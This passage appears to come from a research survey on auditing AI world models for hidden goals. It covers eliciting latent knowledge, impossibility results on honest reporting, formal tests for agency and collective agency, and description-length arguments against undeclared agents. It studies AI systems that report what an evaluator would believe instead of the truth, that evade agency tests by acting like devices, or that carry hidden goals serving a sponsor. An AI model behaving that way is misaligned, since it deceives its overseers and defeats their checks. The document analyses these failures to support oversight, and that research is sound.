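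In the Scientist AI design, every valid sentence has a variable, so "she wants door A" would still have one, but her steps need not depend on it. Bengio and colleagues note that many different programs can implement the same causal model, and that the system has to learn which of them are equivalent. For unobservable variables such as intentions, they argue only that, with enough computation, the system will judge correctly whether the posterior probability lies in a given range. The system would then report the posterior accurately, but where the data can't separate two explanations, their relative odds in the posterior are the same as in the prior.

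A text predictor has another kind of evidence, since people constantly write about what they and others want. This evidence probably helps a lot in practice, though in principle it changes nothing, because talking is behaviour too and a policy can include saying "I want to go left". Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's goals, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A system that learned to predict these judgements would also learn those assumptions. But it might then answer questions about goals with what people would say, even where it has better information.

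### Asking what the system has inferred

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why training a system to answer questions about a goal stored under a name like "drift" may fail to reveal it. In the report's example, an AI uses many complicated devices to guard a diamond in a vault. A predictor within the AI forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. If some sequence replaces the diamond with a fake, the predictor can forecast the picture correctly only if its internal state somehow reflects the swap. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts.

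The developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would perform perfectly on these cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal values into human concepts. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

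| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a device stops the thief | diamond | still there | still there | yes |
| the thief runs off with it | empty pedestal | gone | gone | yes |
| someone swaps in a perfect fake | diamond | gone | still there | no |

The data don't include the case that separates the two reporters, because nobody could label it correctly. If people occasionally mislabel a training case, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

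In the drift example, the direct translator would double the count and report that the woman probably wants door A. A human simulator would report whatever an onlooker would conclude. The two would agree in an ordinary corridor, but they could differ about a firm whose aim shows up only in a pattern across thousands of invoices, the sort of agent an auditor most needs help with.

One way Christiano and colleagues consider for getting better data is to have a trusted operator tamper with the camera and then label the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer would now make mistakes in training. But a reporter that checked for all hundred flaws would make none, and it would still miss a swap that relied on physics unknown to any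 human.

AI assistants could also teach people more science to help them label harder cases. But training a network may produce some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but it might have no part that corresponds to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch. Diamonds are an easy case, because a predictor that tracks what is at each point in space can search every point for one. For goals, it is less clear what to search for, because there is no agreed definition of a goal in simpler terms.

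These counterexamples show only that a training method could fail. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. They do not estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### When correct feedback makes answers honest

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with two extra kinds of variable, one for an agent's decisions and one for the utility that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides. Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the reports, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it. The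 graph has no arrow from sunshine to the utility, because developers can't reward an answer for matching something they don't know.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model. A football referee can be honest and still make a wrong call, either because his linesmen, who are right 99 per cent of the time, make an error or because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes. But if an infallible video review rewards every correct call, he expects to do best by making the call he thinks most likely to be correct, so he has a reason to be honest even when he is mistaken.

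Friedl and colleagues also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide if the agent is sufficiently capable and its observations are enough to determine the answer. A capable agent is one that chooses nearly the best policy however the environment shifts. For example, a capable weather AI that learned that its wind gauge had jammed would stop trusting the gauge and infer the wind from other readings. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that adapts this well must have learned an accurate causal model.

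If the mistakes in feedback are random, the agent may still do best by being honest. But if they follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will repeat them, because matching the evaluator scores higher than telling the truth. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a broader version of the human simulator.

Their main impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Rewarding an agent for saying what is true then leads to the same best policies throughout training as rewarding it for saying what the evaluator believes. If the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

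Suppose developers train a system to say whether an author is selling something, and they check its answers against payment records. Of the 1,000 authors in training, 200 are sellers, and those 200 are exactly the ones with a payment on record. A system that predicts whether an author is selling and a system that predicts whether the records show a payment would both get all 1,000 right. They would give different answers only outside the training data, for example about an author whose sponsor pays her sister's company, because she is selling but has no payment on record.

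The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest system, but training could still do so nearly every time. It also applies only to training that depends on behaviour. A method that inspected the network, or that reliably favoured direct translation for some other reason, would not be indifferent in the required sense. Other assumptions make the problem easier than it is: the agent and the developers share the same list of variables, every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. Without a shared list, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. The theorems about honesty and learnable mistakes also require that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward.

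Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like the Scientist AI. This claim is partly convincing. The Scientist AI is trained to fit fixed data, and no evaluator grades its answers about latent variables. Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to have the Bayesian posterior as its exact minimum, so in theory the posterior scores better than an imitation of some evaluator. But a real network won't reach the exact minimum, and for a question about motives the data contain no correct answer to compare with the network's. Whether the theorem applies in practice depends on how strongly real training favours the factual reading of a sentence over the reading "people would conclude that...".

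### What extra assumptions buy

All these results leave room for assumptions that the data don't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what people value and how rationally they act "normative assumptions", and they recommend looking for a minimal set of them. The noisy-rational rule is a strong normative assumption. Fixing a positive $\beta$ rules out both the reversed planner and the reflex, so observation can narrow down the goal. The inferred goal is then only as good as the rule, which handled the short-sighted chess player badly. Armstrong and Mindermann mention newer work that starts from a noisy-rational planner and lets it adapt to an agent with systematic biases. Whichever planner is assumed, an auditor should want to see it stated beside every goal.

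Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that someone who could observe an agent's optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics could recover its reward, apart from harmless changes of scale. Observing the agent in many environments isn't enough to recover the reward if its rationality is unknown, because their theorem already assumes a policy that covers every situation. Experiments can still rule out some explanations. If someone moves door A to the right-hand end and the woman turns round, "always step left" is wrong, but "always step towards door A" still fits, either as a goal or as a reflex. Interventions can therefore show that a system adapts to changes in its surroundings, which formal tests for agents use, but they don't show whether a variable should be labelled "wants" or "drift".

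Looking inside the agent can reveal more than its behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has a full house and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by losing. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. A program that wanted the money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while a program that wanted to flatter Bob would estimate it from his manner and call if it was below one half. Reading the program would show which motive she has, provided that a variable called "chance of winning" really holds her chance of winning. For a neural network, whether a variable holds what its label says is the original question.

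Researchers can also include agents they programmed themselves in the training data, so that a system can learn how known goals lead to actions and apply this to other agents. This is probably the most practical of the remedies, and it would make it harder for a goal variable to stay empty. But it improves accuracy only for agents that plan in a similar way. A system would learn little from a thousand labelled chess programs about how a marketing director pursues a promotion, since she, like the perfect fake, is outside the training data.

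### Settling for less than full elicitation

Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that safety doesn't require full elicitation. He described the predictor as a classifier with three answers, "true", "false" and "unknown", trained only on statements whose truth is certain, such as proven theorems. He expects its confident "true" and "false" answers to become trustworthy with enough data and computation. The worst remaining failure would be answering "unknown" when the system could have worked out the answer.

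Most questions about harm have no certain answer in advance, so Bengio rephrases "this will cause harm" as "the posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent", which is definitely true or false given the prior and the data. If the system can't confirm this claim, people should treat the action as unsafe. This safety check is usable without a complete account of what the system has inferred, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list of agents, because a system that answers "unknown" whenever someone asks about a hidden sponsor would meet the standard. An auditor would have to treat every such answer as a possible agent.

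The guarantee holds only in the limit of ample data and computation, and it conflicts with the impossibility theorem about the worst case. Bengio's worst case is a system that withholds what it has inferred, but an evaluation simulator could be confidently wrong. Training only on correct labels doesn't exclude such a simulator, because the theorem already assumes perfect labels. Bengio therefore needs training to favour "this is true" over "a checker would accept this". The difference hardly matters in mathematics, where a sound proof checker accepts only what follows from the axioms, but it matters a great deal for motives, which nobody can check so directly.

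## Formal tests for agents that nobody labelled

An auditor who can't rely on a model's labels needs another way to find the agents in it. Researchers have proposed several formal tests. Some compare explanations of what a system has done, while others change the system's surroundings and check whether its behaviour changes. An auditor could apply these tests to a real system or to a component of a world model, such as the garden valve that stood in for the neighbour.

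### Agent or device

The corridor model assumed that somebody was walking there and wanted one of the two doors. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat this as one hypothesis among several. They describe a device by listing what it does in response to each input, and an agent by giving its goal and working out what a planner with that goal would do. Any system fits both kinds of description, so they ask which explains its behaviour better. Half of the prior probability goes to devices and half to agents. If $M_d$ is the average probability that the devices gave to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ is the same average for the agents, Bayes' rule gives

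$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

In the corridor, suppose the only possible device is an object that drifts at random, going either way with probability 0.5 at each step. It has a prior of 0.5, which leaves 0.25 for each door. With $\beta = 1$ as before, the probabilities are:

| Hypothesis | Prior | After two steps towards A | After five steps towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
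| seeks A | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| seeks B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| random drift | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

When the doors were the only options, two steps gave a probability of 0.98. Now two steps give only 0.60, and after five steps there is still about a one-in-nine chance that nobody is walking there.

Random drift is an easy rival to beat, though. If the floor slopes, a ball might roll towards the left end, where door A is, with the same probability of 0.88 per step as a walker who wants A. Suppose half of the devices' prior goes to sloping floors, split evenly between left and right. After five steps to the left, the walker has a probability of 0.64 and the ball 0.32. Another thousand steps would leave the ratio at two to one, because the two hypotheses predict the same thing. To separate them, somebody has to do something, such as swapping the doors:

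| Hypothesis | Prior | After five steps left | Doors swapped, then three steps right | Doors swapped, then three more steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seeks A | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| rolls to the left | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| random drift | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| seeks B, or rolls to the right | 0.375 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Orseau, McGill and Legg tried their comparison on a simulated triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent in their comparison has one of the balloons as its goal. Each device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about $10^{14}$ different sets of rules. The researchers steered the triangle along various paths and computed how well the agent and device explanations fit each path. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so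 the lower score in each row indicates the better explanation, and a difference of 7 means odds of roughly a thousand to one in its favour.

| What the triangle does | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
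| heads for magenta, then turns to green | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect route to the magenta one, with odds of about 98,000 to 1 compared with 940 to 1. Many of the clumsy route's steps are mistakes, but it is longer, and its correct steps together provide more evidence. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect an agent to be efficient.

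The triangle that changes course counts as an agent only because the researchers let agents switch goals. With a fixed goal, agents score 92.1 on that path and devices score much better. A fixed goal also failed in the maze experiments, but here it stops the triangle from being classified as an agent at all.

The wall-following result has a similar weakness. Orseau and colleagues note that a simple reaction explains the triangle's path better than a desire to avoid walls, but none of their agents had a goal concerning walls. A night watchman patrolling a building would leave much the same track, and the test would classify him as a device because the only goals it considers are the four balloons.

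A longer list of goals helps, and in theory one could include every goal and every device that a computer program can express, with shorter programs treated as more probable. But one such device is a planner with the goal written into it. If the planner takes 50 bits to write, the agent explanation can never lead the best device explanation by more than about 50 bits. Penalizing slow programs weakens this limit, but Orseau and colleagues point out that everything may then look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the agents' planning time. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on longer goals. These choices will decide close cases such as a thermostat, where "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

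This test has the great advantage of needing no experiments. An auditor can run it on old records if she knows which system produced them and can model that system's environment well enough to plan in it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to relying on records alone. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so a test based only on what a system does might classify it as an agent. They also point out that a system with a single yes-or-no choice has a policy so short that describing it in terms of a goal can't be any shorter.

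### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximizing firm is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

To make this testable, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the causal graph. They give each variable $V$ a mechanism variable, written $\tilde{V}$, which represents the rule that governs $V$. An experimenter can then change one rule and see whether another changes in response. Most rules don't respond to each other in this way. For example, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law whatever people use the air for. But a decision rule can change, because it depends on what the decision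 will lead to.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese and gives the mouse time to learn about the change.

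| Chance of moving as chosen ($p$) | Chance that the cheese is on the right ($q$) | Finds cheese after choosing right | Finds cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the rule for slipping and the rule for the cheese, so each has an arrow to it. As the last row shows, a change has to be large enough to alter the mouse's decision. An experimenter who only made the floor a little icier would see no reaction and might conclude that the mouse was a device.

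The mouse wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a means of getting it. An experimenter can test this by tossing a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to react to changes in the ice. Its reaction to the rule for the cheese doesn't depend on any later variable, because nothing in the model comes after the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call a link like the one between the cheese rule and the mouse's behaviour terminal, and use such links to tell goals from means.

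They turn the procedure into three algorithms. The discovery algorithm fixes all but two of the variables, mechanism variables included, then changes one of the pair and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. It then cuts connections, as with the coin toss, to find the terminal links. The agency identification algorithm takes the finished graph and marks a variable as a decision if its rule receives a terminal link, and as a utility if its rule sends one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal links belong to the same agent. The mechanism identification algorithm works in reverse, starting with a diagram of agents and goals and working out which links an experiment should find, so designers can use it to check whether their diagram of a system is right.

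The test can reveal influence that an ordinary diagram does not show. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would normally fit such a model to past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommended content, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations affect people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

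An auditor could use the same test inside a world model. For the theory with the garden valve, the auditor asks what would happen if the town stopped fining people. If the theory still predicts that the valve will be closed on nights when an inspector is due, its rule doesn't respond to consequences. If the theory predicts that the valve will be open on those nights too, the auditor should tag it as an agent, whatever its name. This works only if the system answers from the theory it uses for ordinary predictions. If the fines never changed during the period the training data covers, the answer may be little more than a guess.

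### Policies that no longer adapt

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. They assume that agents always choose the best policy, learn about every change, and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. They also assume that the experimenter can replace any rule in the environment with any other. Each assumption can fail in real systems. A mouse that doesn't know the cheese has moved keeps going right, as a ball on a slope would. An agent that recognized the test and preferred to pass as a device could do the same.

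The number of experiments is also a problem. With 20 yes-or-no variables, the simplest version of the discovery algorithm may have to test each pair under all 262,144 settings of the other 18. Kenton and colleagues mention faster procedures, but these usually need further assumptions.

By this criterion, an installed thermostat isn't an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the resulting policy generally isn't, because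 it stays fixed.

This limits what the criterion can find in a predictor. The network that estimates the probabilities is normally fixed once training ends. If it misreports certain answers in a way that serves a goal, but would keep doing so even after that stopped serving the goal, it isn't an agent under this definition. To detect the goal, an auditor would have to treat the training process as part of the system and retrain the network under changed conditions. The mouse example needed five conditions, and training a large network five times would be expensive. Kenton and colleagues accept this inconvenience because they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

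A network with fixed weights can still adapt if its input describes the change. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person that her actions now have different effects. One could presumably tell a language model the same thing, and its answers might change even though its weights did not. So an auditor should try describing the new conditions to the model before doing another training run, although it would prove little if the model didn't react.

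The criterion has become fairly influential. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses it to define "functional agency", which concerns what a system does and leaves open whether it experiences anything.

### A score for goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no test doesn't suit it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a continuous measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

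To calculate it, one first chooses the decisions to study and a utility function $U$ that the system might be pursuing. For every level of success that is possible, one then finds the most random policy that achieves it. "Most random" here means having the highest entropy, so that the policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single choice, these policies follow the noisy-rational rule from the corridor, with a different $\beta$ for each level of success. In a Markov decision process, the measure comes to

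$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi_{\beta}(D \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the noisy-rational policy for $U$, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best value of $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, because the rule then predicts a step towards the cheese with probability $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$. The score is

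$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.19 per trial, it takes about 24 trials on average to reach odds of 100 to 1, compared with seven at 0.69.

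A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The measure does have some desirable properties. Multiplying the utility by ten doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

When nobody knows an agent's goal, one can score the agent against a class of utility functions and take the highest score. The researchers tested this on a 40-square grid where an agent has to reach a corner without stepping off a cliff, using a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. For an agent that departed from its best move a tenth of the time, the score was 2.4 with the environment's official reward and 26.1 with the fitted utility function. An auditor who tested only the official reward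 would have seen little sign of the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

A further experiment, which widened the target from one square to four, suggests why. The best policy's score under the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the target is easy to hit. Its score under a fitted utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and a utility function for just those squares predicted its behavior better than the official reward did. The search for a utility function isn't guaranteed to find the best one. With the one-square target, it reached only 34.3, less than the official reward's 37.8.

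The class of goals also has to exclude some goals, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. But if the class omits the variable that the system is actually pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

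One of their theorems makes this mistake easier to avoid. If a decision can affect a distant outcome only through a set of nearer variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variables as towards the distant outcome. For instance, if a sponsor wants to dominate a market in ten years, measuring goal-directedness towards next year's sales, contracts and regulations should reveal the sponsor, provided that these variables cover every route to success.

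Computing MEG requires trying out different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. An auditor can't try out different policies for the neighbour in real life, but she might be able to in the world model if it simulates the neighbourhood well.

### Which changes count

MacDermott and colleagues also criticize the causal definition. In their example, the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is. The causal structure is the same as in the earlier mouse example, but the algorithms find an agent only if somebody designates the cheese's position as a mechanism variable, and the definition doesn't determine whether that designation is correct.

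Kenton and colleagues say that a change to a mechanism applies to every repetition of the situation, so the mouse can learn from it, while an ordinary change affects a single trial. This distinction helps with laboratory mice but less with events that happen once, such as a merger or an election. The objection seems right as a criticism of the definition, though an auditor who states which changes she counts can still get a useful answer.

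MEG avoids the distinction, but it depends only on how a system behaves in the situations it actually meets. A ball on a slope therefore scores as high as a walker for the goal of reaching door A, about 0.33 per step. The table shows how far the tests differ on some simple systems. The values in the MEG column are estimates, because the researchers did not measure these cases.

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
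|---|---|---|---|
| ball on a slope | uncertain until someone moves the doors | not an agent | scores the same as a walker |
| thermostat | borderline | agent only together with its designers | high for room temperature |
| fixed network that plays Go well | agent | agent only together with its training | probably high for winning |

The Go example comes from Orseau and colleagues, who discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves without searching ahead. Its weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts the network's behaviour well. For an auditor worried about what a fixed network will do next, this answer seems more useful than the causal one.

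MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by measuring MEG while somebody intervenes on the environment, which they leave to future work. In the corridor, for example, door A could be at the left end in half of the trials and at the right end in the others. The walker would still step towards it 88 per cent of the time and score 0.33. The ball would go left wherever the door is, so exactly half of its steps would be towards door A, and its best $\beta$ and its score would both be 0. The ball would still score 0.33 for the goal of reaching the left end, unless someone also changed where a step to the left leads, for example with a moving floor.

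### The choice of variables

For all of these tests, somebody must first decide what the system is and which variables describe it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions holds only relative to choices the observer makes, which together form a reference frame.

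The boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on a choice. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which may be part of the agent or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. Goals raise a similar problem. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock can count as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction. Adaptation also depends on a choice, because a policy that reacts to every input adapts if any change of output counts, but it is also one fixed rule that never changes.

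Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and give no formal proof. On the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who had already accepted that their results depend on the variables in the model. In an example from that paper, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or not. Three people who include different variables find different decisions and goals:

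| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
| thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

All three descriptions are reasonable, and each reflects a choice that someone made for a purpose. Once the variables are fixed, the result depends on how the system behaves, so frame-dependence doesn't make the tests arbitrary. But whoever chooses the variables can influence the result. A company choosing them for its own audit could leave out the outcome that its system pursues. It seems better to let an auditor try several lists of variables and tag a component if it looks like an agent under any sensible list. This would give some thermostats tags they don't need, but that does little harm compared with missing a hidden sponsor.

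### Agents made of several parts

The boundary matters most when the agent is a group. For example, a firm might have an analyst who forecasts the profit on each product and a salesman who promotes whichever has the highest forecast. The firm pays the analyst for accurate forecasts and the salesman for following them. If product X earns 3 and product Y earns 5, the salesman promotes Y. If the profits are swapped, the forecasts change and he promotes X. The firm reliably pursues profit, although neither employee is trying to make a profit.

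This is a version of actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses actions that a critic rates highly and the critic learns to predict the real reward. When Kenton and colleagues applied their algorithms to it, they found two agents, an actor that seeks high ratings and a critic that seeks accurate predictions. The critic responds to changes in how actions lead to rewards, but the actor doesn't as long as the critic's ratings stay fixed. An auditor who tested them separately would therefore find two harmless goals and miss the one that matters, which is the whole system's pursuit of reward. Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler diagram with a single reward-seeking agent and considered it accurate too, but they did not explain what justified merging the parts.

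In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ascribe agency to a group when one can predict its joint behaviour by treating it as the rational pursuit of a goal. The group needs no leader or shared plan, and none of its members has to know about the goal. The researchers describe the members in a detailed causal model and the group in a simpler one. The simpler model must be a valid abstraction, which roughly means that it preserves the causal relationships of the detailed model when several variables are combined into one. The actor-critic system passes this test with the reward as its goal.

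Any variable with constant utility counts as a perfectly rational agent, because nothing it does could be a mistake. To exclude these empty cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. The rock in the pipe fails this condition, as does a ball that rolls left whatever happens to the doors.

The result still depends on the definition of rationality. The researchers' main criterion is that an agent chooses the best response to everything else in the model, but they show that some groups are collective agents only under a different criterion. They think other ideas of rationality may be relevant for AI systems that interact with copies of themselves or can read each other's parameters.

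Algorithms for finding agents can also merge two agents into one. When Kenton and colleagues tried theirs on a person and a robot assistant that share one utility, the algorithms assigned all of the pair's decisions to one agent. That may be good enough for predicting what the pair will do, but an auditor who wants to know whether the robot would still help if the person's wishes changed needs to keep them apart. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, two agents affect only each other's utility, and the algorithms fail to recognize one of them as an agent.

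To look for a collective agent, an auditor needs a causal model of the parts and a guess about which of them belong together. Twenty components can form more than a million groups, so she can't test them all. In the firm, she might start with the analyst and the salesman because one uses the other's forecasts. She would then have to change which product is profitable and let both adjust before looking at what the firm promotes. If she held the forecasts fixed, as one does when testing the salesman alone, the results would not show that the firm pursues profit.

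## Arguments that an undeclared agent would be improbable

An auditor can't test every group of components in a world model, so it matters how likely an undeclared agent is. Bengio and colleagues argue that one is very unlikely, because a hidden goal would make a theory longer and less accurate, and because training would have to produce a rare pattern of errors in the network by accident.

### What a hidden goal costs

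Under the Scientist AI's prior, each extra bit of description halves a theory's probability. Bengio and colleagues (2025) apply this penalty to a theory that explains the data but also encodes a hidden goal. Ten extra bits for the goal would divide the theory's prior probability by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and an elaborate goal would need many more bits.

Bengio and colleagues expect a second penalty, because a theory will probably fit the data worse if an undeclared agent's goal changes the theory's predictions. The network that works out what a theory implies also has limited computing power, so planning a takeover would leave it with less for accurate predictions elsewhere. They add that this threat needs more research.

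The argument is strong against a goal that explains nothing. Suppose someone adds to the lawn theory a ten-bit rule that distorts one answer a year in favour of a company selling garden hoses. The longer theory starts about a thousand times less probable than the original, and it becomes even less probable whenever the data contradict a distorted answer.

An agent that helps to explain the data can be worth the extra bits needed to describe it. Including the neighbour, for example, improves the predictions, and after a few months of observations that improvement could outweigh the bits added. A theory of human writing would need a great many such agents. Once the theory contains the machinery for planning, adding another agent takes few extra bits, whether or not that agent is declared.

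Limited computing power could even make undeclared agents more likely. Bengio and colleagues argue that when a theory takes a lot of computation to use, the network tends to underestimate how well it fits the data. They use this to explain why scientists need chemistry as well as quantum physics. Planning also takes a lot of computation. Modelling a neighbour who weighs her lawn against a fine as a valve that opens on dry nights is less accurate but takes less computation. The same limit that discourages elaborate plots could therefore also lead the network to represent real agents as ordinary mechanisms.

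### How declared variables change the price

Designers could use declared agent variables to increase the number of bits needed to describe an undeclared agent. Suppose a planning routine takes 2,000 bits and each agent takes 50 more. A theory of a town already includes the routine because it has to describe ordinary people. If any mechanism may call the routine, a mechanism labelled "valve" can be an undeclared agent for an extra 50 bits. If only declared agent variables may call it, the valve needs its own copy, which raises the extra length to 2,050 bits.

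The undeclared agent can repay this cost by improving the theory's predictions. Doubling the probability of something that then happens gains one bit.

| | Any mechanism may call the planner | Only declared agent variables may call it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one undeclared agent | 50 bits | 2,050 bits |
| Gain needed per observation, with 10,000 observations | 0.005 bits | 0.205 bits |
| Gain needed per observation, with 10 million observations | 0.000005 bits | 0.000205 bits |
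| Cost of 100 undeclared agents | 5,000 bits | 7,000 bits |

A gain of 0.005 bits corresponds to raising the probability assigned to what happens from 0.500 to 0.502, whereas a gain of 0.205 bits corresponds to raising it from 0.50 to 0.58. The restriction therefore considerably increases the improvement an undeclared agent must provide when the dataset is small, but it doesn't rule the agent out. With ten million observations, even the stricter requirement is a very small improvement per observation. Undeclared agents could also share one extra copy of the planner, so a hundred of them would need only 70 bits each.

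The restriction works best when a declared variable could make the same predictions as the undeclared agent. The declared neighbour takes 50 bits to describe, and a valve with its own planner takes 2,050. Because both predict the same lawns, no amount of lawn data can change the odds against the valve, which are $2^{2000}$ to 1, or about $10^{602}$ to 1. Without the restriction, the two descriptions would be about equally long, and the prior would barely favour the correct label.

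However, a declared variable that can hold only one fixed goal will predict a firm with rival departments badly, and an undeclared planner may then improve predictions enough to offset its 2,050 bits. A mechanism can also imitate an agent without any planner. To offset its length, a fixed rule of 300 bits would need to improve predictions by only 0.03 bits per observation over 10,000 observations, and the restriction wouldn't affect it. Neither Scientist AI paper proposes this kind of restriction.

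### Agents that no line of the theory describes

The bits argument assumes that a theory needs extra instructions to contain an agent. Paul Christiano challenged this assumption in a 2016 post that Bengio and colleagues cite when they discuss hidden goals. He considered the universal prior, which treats every program that could produce the data as a hypothesis and gives an $n$-bit program a weight of $2^{-n}$.

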